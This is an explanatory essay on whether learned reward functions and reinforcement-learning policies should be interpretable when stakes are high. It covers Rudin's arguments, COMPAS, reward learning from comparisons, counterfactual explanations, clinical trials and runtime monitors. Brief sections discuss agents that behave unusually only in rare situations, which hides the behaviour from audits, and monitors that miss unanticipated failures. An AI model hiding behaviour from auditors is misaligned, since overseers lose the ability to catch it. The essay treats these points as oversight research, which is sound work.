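# Should learned reward functions and agent policies be interpretable in high-stakes settings?

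## Reward functions, policies and what it means to interpret them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes an action, and a reward function gives the outcome a numerical score. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that its later actions earn a higher total score. Engineers can write a reward function by hand for a game that keeps score. For many real tasks, nobody knows how to write one, so developers train a second model to infer it from people's judgments. The learned reward function and the policy are then usually both neural networks, and a person can't make sense of them by reading their millions or billions of numerical weights.

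Researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable to use models that people cannot read when an agent might fly an aircraft or choose a patient's treatment. Some want models that people can read directly, while others think it is enough to explain, test or monitor unreadable ones. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what "interpretable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers used the word as if it had an agreed meaning, when it had none.

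### One aircraft chasing another

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, for example, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a small flight simulator to fly one jet in relation to another. In their Chase task, the second jet turns at random, and the agent has to keep it in view at a steady distance without flying too low.

The state describes the situation at one moment, here with 37 numbers for the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of both jets. An action is a set of four control demands (pitch, roll, yaw and thrust), and the agent issues a new set about once a second. Its policy maps each state to an action. A flight lasts 20 steps, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

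After every step the reward function produces a number. For Chase, Bewley and colleagues wrote this one:

reward = −( |distance − 20| + 10 × sighting error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50 )

The sighting error is the angle between the direction of the jet's nose and the direction of its target, and roll is the tilt of the wings. Suppose the agent flies level with the target dead ahead, 35 units away, at a safe altitude. The reward is −15. At an altitude of 45 it would be −115. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, so holding the safe position for all 20 steps gives −300. (Many training algorithms also count later rewards for slightly less.)

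Anyone who can follow the formula can see what it favours and argue with it. For example, a pilot might well object that one step below the altitude floor carries a penalty of 100, the same as trailing five units too far back for a whole flight. The team spent several hours on the formulas for its three tasks and thought many others would have been equally reasonable. Real experts' preferences would be harder to write down, because pilots recognise good handling without being able to say what makes it good.

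### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by asking people only to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs they declined. One neural network learned to predict rewards that fitted the choices. A second network, the policy, trained on those predicted rewards and produced new behaviour for people to compare. A simulated agent learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

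To get from choices to numbers, the method uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let G be the return of a trajectory under some candidate reward function. Then

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(A) − G(B)))

If flight B has a return of 3 and flight A a return of 1, the exponent is −2 and the probability is about 0.88. Equal returns give 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives about 0.98. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work similarly, because the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

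Training adjusts the reward function to minimise the sum of −log P over all the comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the person chose the flight with return 3, the penalty is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the person chose the other flight, the penalty is −log 0.12, or about 2.1, and training changes the rewards to reduce it.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Adding 50 to both leaves the probability at 0.88, so a single learned reward is meaningful only in comparison with others. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change preferences between flights of equal length, but it can change behaviour when the agent influences how long an episode lasts. Positive rewards at each step encourage the agent to prolong the episode and negative ones encourage it to finish sooner, which is why Bewley and colleagues kept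 all rewards negative in a landing task.

The formula also simplifies how people choose. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), it assumes that preferences depend only on reward differences and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C. Both assumptions fail in practice. People also make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 0.95. But some errors are systematic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may favour a confident answer that happens to be wrong, and a reward function fitted to such choices will favour confidence. Making the function readable would let people see this bias but would not correct it.

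Developers train the reward models for language models with the same formula. A prompt and a response replace the flight, and one score for the whole response replaces the return. In the usual method, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. People then compare responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Scores of 3 and 1 again imply an 88% chance that a labeller prefers the first response. Because the zero point is arbitrary, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, shifted the scores so that the labellers' own sample answers averaged zero.

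### Readable models and explanations of unreadable ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and one that its owner keeps secret. "Opaque model" means the same thing. An inherently interpretable, or readable, model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can follow how it gets from input to output. Decision trees are the usual example. A tree for the jet might first test whether the altitude is below 50, then whether the distance exceeds 40, and so on until it reaches a leaf that holds an action or a reward.

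A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after training, while the opaque model stays in use. The explanation may be a simpler model that imitates the original, or a saliency map, which shows which parts of an input most change the output. It is faithful if it describes what the model computes, but matching the model's outputs does not guarantee that. Suppose that in every recorded flight, the jet flew slowly whenever it flew low. A decision tree that tests altitude could then choose the same actions as a network that responds only to airspeed. The tree would still misdescribe the network, and their actions would differ when the jet flew fast at low altitude.

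Explanations also differ in scope, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) traces this distinction through the field's earlier surveys. A local explanation covers one action in one situation, such as a left bank at the twelfth second. A global explanation describes the whole policy, including whether it ever takes the jet below 50 and under what conditions. Local explanations might be enough for an accident investigator, but someone who has to approve the aircraft before it flies needs a global one. Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one, because changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, as Lipton notes.

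A model may be readable in one sense but not another. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its calculations in reasonable time, and he distinguishes the effort of working out one output from the effort of understanding the entire model. The gap between the two widens quickly as a decision tree grows. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests to reach any one action, but a reader who wants to know everything it might do has to study 1,023 tests. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrote policies as plain step-by-step programs, then measured the first kind of effort by how long each program took to compute one action and the second by the program's size in bytes.

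So no family of models is inherently readable. Lipton argues that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readability also depends on the inputs. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy for a video game has to refer to objects on the screen, because even a short tree is nearly meaningless if it tests the brightness of individual pixels.

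Trees that imitate networks cause the most confusion. Training a simple model to copy a complex one is called distillation, and researchers do it for two different purposes. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled a network into a tree, used the tree as the controller and proved properties of its behaviour. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), the original policy keeps control and the tree serves only as input for explaining it. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper on that approach, presents a path through the tree as the rules that the agent *may* have followed, since the tree only approximates the agent.

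The literature does not classify these cases consistently. Saulières classes the tree of Bastani and colleagues as a surrogate model, a substitute that helps people understand an opaque policy, whereas the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues counts trees that imitate another policy as interpretable policies. The right label depends on which model chooses the actions. If the tree flies the jet, it is a readable policy. Its departures from the network may make the flying better or worse, but the tree still shows correctly why the jet turned. When the network is flying, the same tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it misdescribes the agent wherever the two disagree. A tree that agreed with the network on 95% of steps would misdescribe roughly one step in every 20-step flight.

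The same test works for reward functions, except that a reward function is used mainly during training. A reward tree is readable in the full sense if the agent trained on the rewards the tree produced. If the agent trained on a neural network's rewards and someone fitted a tree to them afterwards, the tree is an explanation. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses this distinction to classify earlier work on reward functions.

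### What makes a setting high-stakes

Rudin describes high-stakes decisions as those that deeply affect human lives. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. Bastani and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, where they say a learned controller should come with proof that it satisfies safety properties. Good average performance gives little assurance of safety there, because a rare failure can kill many people.

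Lipton attributes the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what a model's test score measures and the harm its errors do in use, so high stakes alone do not create a need to look inside a model. The pneumonia model could score well on past patients and still be dangerous to future ones.

### Why the reward function and the policy need separate checks

An agent can go wrong because it learned the wrong objective or because it pursues the right one badly. Watching it act often doesn't show which. If the jet keeps losing its target, the reward function may undervalue keeping the target in sight, or the policy may not have learned to turn fast enough. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) therefore argues for examining the reward function directly, ideally before any agent trains on it.

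A driving example, adapted from an earlier one, illustrates how an agent can learn the wrong objective. The agent learns a reward function from recordings of a human driver. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the agent learns to assign a high reward to braking while the light is on. This reward function fits every recording, but the light is an effect of braking, and the driver brakes for other reasons, such as a pedestrian in the road. A policy trained on this reward function would have no incentive to brake for the pedestrian while the light was off. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the error, but a person who could read the reward function would see at once that it depends on the indicator.

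Michaud and colleagues add that reward functions may be easier to understand than policies, because an objective is often simpler than the means of reaching it. In an example they take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but can predict the destination. They expect this difference to grow, because the policies of more capable agents will become more complex while human objectives stay about as complex as they are now.

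This is an argument from plausibility, and a simple objective can have a complicated representation. The reward models that score language models' answers can have 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*. Even if the goal of a helpful answer is simple, that simplicity is not visible in the weights. Michaud and colleagues themselves expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand. Their claim is a reason to look at the reward function first, but it gives little assurance that a person will be able to read it.

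A sound reward function also doesn't guarantee a sound policy, because training optimises imperfectly. The Chase formula penalises every step below an altitude of 50, but an agent that rarely encountered steep dives in training may still follow its target below that altitude. Reading the formula would not reveal this, so someone would have to examine the policy or test it in flight.

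## The case for requiring inherently interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs as well. She developed the argument for models that predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again or a borrower will default, and an official or a company then acts on the prediction. Her main examples are not agents, so the argument needs testing before anyone applies it to a reward function or a policy.

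### Rudin's five premises

Rudin's most important premise is that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. If they weren't, people might reasonably accept an opaque model's faults. She makes the claim mainly for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of prior arrests. On such data, she finds little difference in performance between neural networks and much simpler models. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and retraining.

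Recent comparisons support Rudin only in part. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable model scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for boosted trees and 0.8440 for a large pretrained network. It also processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the network took about 19 minutes. But Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that a readable model did worse. Across 13 datasets, opaque models ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. They conclude that their results tend to count against Rudin's position. However, an additive model can't represent interactions between features, so a readable model that can, such as a decision tree, might have closed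 the gap.

Rudin also holds that explanations of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model, so an explanation of a model that people still need must be wrong somewhere. Someone looking at a single case can't tell whether the explanation is wrong there. This is a good argument against using a simple model as a stand-in for an entire opaque one, but it doesn't rule out true statements about part of a model's behaviour. A proof that a controller never lets a jet descend below an altitude of 50 would be faithful without replacing the controller.

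Some critics of explanations go further, but it is too strong to say in general that an explanation matches a model's reasoning only by chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the critics' view in order to answer it. Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt models' predictions from explanations alone, and the best method they tried accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs. When they shuffled the explanations, the rebuilt predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The explanations therefore contained real information about the models. But the test measures only agreement with outputs, which doesn't guarantee that an explanation matches a model's reasoning.

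Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of an image classifier whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical. The maps don't show how the network uses the parts of the image they highlight. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that local explanations can expose details that a global account misses, provided researchers limit their use and validate them. That is a fair defence of explanations as tools for investigation, but a defendant who wants to contest a risk score needs to know how it was calculated.

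Opaque scores are also hard to combine with facts outside the database. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, does not factor in how serious the current crime is, according to Rudin. Judges have to weigh that separately and may not know the score omits it. With a readable model, they could see what was missing.

Some defenders of opaque models think it is enough to tell people what change would have reversed a decision, for example that $1,000 less debt would have got an applicant the loan. Rudin objects that the most useful advice depends on the person. One applicant might find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, and the lender rarely knows which.

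Her last premise is that complicated models make human error more likely. Staff may enter the inputs wrongly, and an explanation adds a second model to troubleshoot.

### COMPAS and a three-rule alternative

According to Rudin, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff type into a survey. If they get each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error across 130 factors is about 73% (1 − 0.99^130). For a model with three inputs, the chance is about 3%.

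The company that owns COMPAS, equivant, disputes this kind of count. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answers an earlier paper that counted 137 inputs, the company says that most of them record a person's needs and don't enter the risk score. If only ten inputs entered the score, the chance of an error that could affect it would be about 10%. The 73% figure is therefore reliable only for the whole survey. It also depends on the number of hand-typed inputs, so a readable model with 130 of them would have the same problem, although people could trace a mistake more easily.

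Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest if none of its rules applies. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of false positives and false negatives are similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can read the list and see what to object to, such as the rule that predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record.

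An algorithm called CORELS found the rules. It searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS took less than a minute to find the best possible list for the Broward County data by this measure. Such searches can be much slower on other problems. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that the methods designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train.

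Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important data-processing error in the two-year Broward County datasets built by the news organisation ProPublica. Error rates from those datasets therefore need some caution, but the short list and COMPAS were tested on the same data, so the error wouldn't obviously favour the short list.

COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for Rudin because she believes it would be readable if its owner published it, and the harm she describes comes largely from secrecy. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the score and concluded that it may depend on age in a nonlinear way, contrary to the company's description. They also found some low scores and couldn't tell whether these were mistakes. Publication would settle such questions about COMPAS, but a neural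 network would remain unreadable even if its weights were published.

The secrecy also contributed to a dispute about race. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race, age and criminal history among its inputs. In the fitted model, race was still associated with the scores after controlling for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that the fitted model could match the scores without computing them the way COMPAS does.

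For example, suppose a score doesn't use race and gives 6 points to everyone under 25 and 2 points to everyone else. If 70% of one racial group and 30% of another are under 25, the groups' average scores are 4.8 and 3.2. A model that predicts the score from race alone will find a gap of 1.6 points. Adding age as a linear term may not remove the whole gap, because a straight line can't match the sudden drop at 25. The fitted model can then predict the scores better by using race to make up some of the difference, but it would be false to say that a person scored high because of race.

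Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, likewise concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased. That doesn't establish that COMPAS is fair, because a model that never uses race can still give one group higher scores through age and criminal history, and people may have good reasons to object. If the model were published, they could argue about those reasons directly.

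### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin expects that short lists like this one are not just lucky finds. Her reasoning starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. If the best model is wrong on 30% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 31%.

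*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) works out the formal argument, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an informal version. Suppose the Rashomon set, the set of models about as accurate as the best one, is large enough to contain some complicated model and every model within a distance δ of it. If every complicated model has a simple one within δ, the Rashomon set must also contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds that a larger set tends to contain more of these simple models.

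The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a simple model can always closely match a complex one. Decision trees can approximate almost any function if they are allowed to grow, but a tree with thousands of leaves is no longer readable. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a good simple model only where a small one can approximate the function well enough. It also gives no easy way to find that model, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that even proving one exists is difficult in practice. As a rule of thumb, they suggest running several very different algorithms. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and searching for a readable model is worthwhile.

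Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that large sets of about equally accurate models arise mainly from noise, meaning that identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, one person may be arrested again while another of the same age and with the same record is not. When data are noisy, complicated models tend to fit accidents of the training data, so modellers have to use simpler ones, many of which perform about equally well. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had described the same pattern to Breiman. All his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

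The same explanation also limits the argument. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the labels contain much less noise and the Rashomon set may be much smaller. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. Her earlier paper was more hopeful about images. It described networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and these were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But they are only partly interpretable, because people can see which parts the network matched, while the measure of similarity is itself learned.

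### Two proposed mandates

Rudin proposes two rules for policymakers, partly because she thinks European data-protection law may require an explanation without clearly requiring a faithful one. The stronger rule would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would allow opaque models but require organisations that introduce them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators and customers could then judge whether any gain in accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability.

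She thinks interpretability must be required because companies can charge for a secret model, while a three-rule list is hard to sell. The people harmed by a mistake, such as prisoners, are not the company's customers. She concedes that applying the stronger rule too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems, and suggests that public bodies might pay a lump sum for a readable model and release it.

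The effect of the stronger rule depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. In the original version, a critic could block an opaque model by producing an equally good readable one. Rudin, Chen and colleagues later restated the rule so that deployers must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. Because a failed search for one proves very little, they expect opaque models to pass rarely, if ever. The weaker rule avoids this problem, but a company could make its product look better by putting little effort into the readable alternative.

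### From predictions to rewards and policies

The case for interpretability is stronger for a learned reward function than for an ordinary predictive model. Bewley and colleagues, who cite Rudin and learn rewards as trees of about 20 leaves, point out that a reward function explains the preferences people expressed, sets the agent's aim, and causally links those preferences to the agent's behaviour. A mistake in a reward function can therefore affect everything the agent learns to do, whereas a mistake in a recidivism model affects the people it scores.

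It is harder to say whether an equally good readable reward function exists. People's comparisons are noisy, which should help Rudin's case, and the jet's state consists of meaningful numbers such as altitude and distance. Language is less promising because a reward model for text has no such ready-made variables.

Two reward functions can predict people's choices equally well and still train different agents, since they may disagree about behaviour that nobody has compared. For example, the function that rewarded braking when a dashboard light was on fitted every recording of the human driver. A large Rashomon set of reward functions is therefore partly a sign that the data don't determine which behaviour to reward. A fair test of a readable reward function would have to measure how the agents trained on it behave, as well as its accuracy on the comparisons.

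For policies, small differences can accumulate. Suppose a tree chooses the same action as a neural network on 95% of steps, and its disagreements are independent. About 64% of 20-step flights would then include at least one different action, and each one would change the jet's position for the next decision. A tree that usually chooses the same action as the network therefore may not earn a similar return, which the Rashomon argument depends on.

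Rudin, Chen and colleagues list as an open question when a readable policy can perform as well as an opaque one. They mention a method whose rule-based policies did slightly worse than the neural networks they imitated. The method may have imitated the networks poorly, or there may have been no good short set of rules to find.

Some tasks have a good readable policy. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) proves that, for mazes, some optimal policy is a readable decision tree. This result covers only one kind of task, and Kohler and colleagues found that the type of policy that best balances readability and reward depends on the problem.

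Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define the effect differently, so their results may not supply the missing evidence. They say it occurs when policies trained on the same data behave identically but differ internally. They trained 100 neural networks to copy an optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Software that works out every situation a policy can reach showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished the jobs, though many ranked the input features differently in importance.

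This doesn't show that a simple policy exists. All 100 policies were neural networks, and the 82 that agreed had learned the same behaviour. Rudin's argument relies on having many *different* good functions, some of which may be simpler than others. Whether a short decision tree could drive the taxi depends on how complicated that behaviour is, not on how many networks learned it.

The experiment gives another reason to want readable policies. Gross and colleagues tested five of the matching networks with seven jobs instead of five. One still always succeeded, two never did, and the others succeeded 94% and 18% of the time. No test on the original task could have distinguished them. Reading the policies might have revealed the difference, but the researchers didn't try that.

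Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, use a definition closer to Rudin's and group together policies with nearly the same return. In an example they constructed, the agent starts down one of many branches at random and earns the same reward whatever it does. Each policy acts unusually on just one branch. An auditor can ask what the policy would do in one situation at a time. With 1,000 branches and 100 questions, the auditor has at most about a 10% chance of identifying the policy. Auditing is hard here because the unusual behaviour is confined to one branch, and it can be easy when each answer reveals a lot. If the policy were a readable tree, the auditor could look for the unusual behaviour by reading it.

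The example also shows why Rudin's stronger mandate is harder to apply to agents. Every policy in it has the same return, yet one might do something dangerous on its unusual branch. A regulator who compared policies by return alone would rate them equally and could require the readable one even if it were more dangerous. "The same level of performance" would therefore also have to cover safety in rare situations. The reporting mandate is easier to adapt, since a developer could publish the return and known failures of the best readable policy it found and describe how hard it had searched.

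## The case for explaining, testing or monitoring opaque models instead

Most people who defend opaque models agree that someone has to check the models, but they disagree with Rudin and with one another about how. Some want explanations that help people challenge decisions. Others distrust explanations almost as much as Rudin does and would rather have clinical trials. Like her, they write mainly about models that advise people, so their arguments also need some adjustment before they apply to an agent.

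### Explaining a decision without opening the model

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. For example, it may be enough to tell a loan applicant that the lender refused because their income was £30,000, and would have agreed if it had been £45,000.

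This is a counterfactual explanation. It gives different values for one or more inputs that would have changed the output if all the other inputs had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered set of inputs that produces the desired output while keeping this total low:

distance = sum over all inputs of (size of the change ÷ typical spread of that input)

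A feature's typical spread is the median gap between people's values and the median value. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. Dividing each change by the spread gives a distance of 1.5 for earning £15,000 more and 2.5 for owing £5,000 less. If either change would secure the loan, the lender tells the applicant about the income change because its distance is smaller. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by rerunning the model with the new income, and the lender doesn't have to reveal the model.

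In one test, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One black student would have received an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. This counterfactual is evidence that the prediction depended on race, and it gives the student something to contest. But the same network's counterfactuals for white students changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual shows only some of what a decision depends on, so one that leaves out race can't show that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias.

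Rudin's objection, that the easiest change differs from person to person, applies to the distance formula because the spread of incomes among all applicants doesn't reflect one applicant's chances of a pay rise. She adds that the difficulty can change as the person tries to follow the advice, and that the model doesn't use facts outside its database, such as an employer's plan to close. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which inputs a person can realistically change. These steps would help, but they can't account for facts the lender never recorded. The formula also treats inputs as independent, but a new job might raise the applicant's income and reset their length of employment.

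These are good objections to counterfactuals as advice, but they matter less when someone wants to contest a decision. If the lender recorded an income of £30,000 and the applicant earns £45,000, the applicant can see the mistake immediately from the explanation, regardless of what they would find easy to change. But a mistake in an input that the explanation doesn't mention could still go unnoticed.

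Counterfactuals are less useful for explaining agents. A counterfactual might show that the jet banked left because its target was 12 degrees to the left, and would have flown straight if the angle had been 3 degrees. But a crash may result from 20 such decisions, and changing the first would change the situations in which the agent made the rest.

### Testing performance instead of seeking understanding

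Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to defend opaque models in medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarise his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before answering it. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. A less accurate model puts their health at risk, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that risk.

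Medical history gives this argument some support, because plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. A readable model could mislead people in a similar way if they mistook its associations for causes.

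In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also put performance first. They agree with Rudin that a post-hoc explanation may not give the real reasons for an output, and call the false impression it leaves "ersatz understanding". If regulators required explanations, developers might have to avoid the complex models that do best on images and genetic data.

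Babic and colleagues would have regulators require well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices, to measure how well a device works in the hands of its intended users. This would be a major change, because most of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by then only had to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and were usually cleared without a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users vary the inputs and see how the output changes.

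They partly agree with Rudin. They accept simple models where complex ones do no better, and they make an exception for decisions about scarce resources. To decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, for example, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair and open procedure.

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors have to interpret its output and decide whether to act on it, and they may reject good advice from a system they can't understand. A less accurate model that they understand might therefore do more good. This is a strong objection to choosing a model on accuracy alone, but a weaker one to the trials Babic and colleagues propose, because a trial that tracked patients' health would capture the effects of doctors ignoring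 the model.

### What trials leave out

A more serious objection is that trials show how a model performs only under the conditions tested. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. It could do well in tests at a hospital with the same machines and fail when the hospital replaced them. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise considers opacity a problem partly because it can be harder to ensure that an opaque model will work in new settings.

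Using a model can also change the conditions, as Lipton points out with the pneumonia model. A trial in which that model directed treatment might have exposed the danger to asthma patients if enough of them took part, but some could have died. A doctor who could read the model might have spotted the problem without putting anyone at risk.

The objection is stronger for an agent, because each of its actions affects what it faces next. If the jet's target can turn left, turn right or fly straight at each of 20 steps, it has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible routes, and no realistic test could include them all.

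Testers don't need to try every route if their sample resembles the routes the jet will fly. After 3,000 flights without a crash, they could be 95% confident that the crash rate was below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about 3 million flights without a crash. Engineers can run that many in a simulator, which is an advantage over drug trials. But the result is only as reliable as the simulator, and it stops applying if conditions change, as they did when Gross and colleagues gave their taxi networks extra jobs.

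The comparison with aspirin is therefore weaker for agents. A drug doesn't choose the situations it acts in, and a developer who retrains an agent has in effect made a new drug. But a readable policy would need testing too. Reading it shows what the agent would do in an untested situation, though not what would happen next. A rule that makes the jet climb whenever it falls below an altitude of 50 looks sensible, but in a steep dive the jet may start to climb too late. Someone who had read the rule would at least know to test steep dives.

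A learned reward function is harder to test than a policy because it is itself the agent's measure of success, whereas a medical trial tests a treatment against a separate measure, such as survival. Developers can train an agent on the reward function and ask people to judge the resulting behaviour, but those people may have the same biases as the people whose choices produced it. A reward function also determines which outcomes matter more, much as a rule for allocating dialysis machines does. The exception that Babic and colleagues make for such rules is therefore a reason to want readable reward functions, even for those who would accept an opaque policy after enough testing.

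### Monitoring an opaque agent in use

Monitoring can catch some failures that trials miss. For example, a simple altitude check could take control from the jet's neural network whenever the jet fell below 80. People could read the check even though they couldn't read the network, and it would work on routes that no trial had included.

However, the designers of such a check would have to anticipate the danger, and the check would have to act in time. An altitude check would not help with an agent that keeps losing its target. For the car that learned to value braking only while a dashboard light was on, a useful monitor would have to recognise pedestrians itself, which is much of the problem the car was supposed to solve.

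Monitoring is especially important when nobody reviews an agent's actions before it takes them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a model advises a doctor, the doctor can catch some of its mistakes. The jet's controller issues new commands every second, so any safeguard has to be automatic or built into the controller.

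### Whether "interpretable" is clear enough to require

Regulators may struggle to require interpretability if researchers can't agree on what it means. Lipton separates several things people might want: to follow the whole calculation, to understand each part of the model on its own, or to know that the training procedure will reliably find a solution. A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a linear model with thousands of weights has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody can take in all the weights at once.

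Someone could read even a single weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Lipton's example, a model might associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs include old age. Older people may be both more vulnerable to flu and more likely to get vaccinated, so the vaccine can appear harmful if the model leaves out age.

Lipton also warns that a demand for transparency may sometimes be a concession to institutions' prejudice against new methods. Using simpler models to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care. He suggests that better performance measures could reduce the need for interpretation. Regulators worried about racial bias, for instance, could measure error rates for each group. This is sensible when people can specify their concerns, but, as Lipton recognises, some aims are hard to put into a formula.

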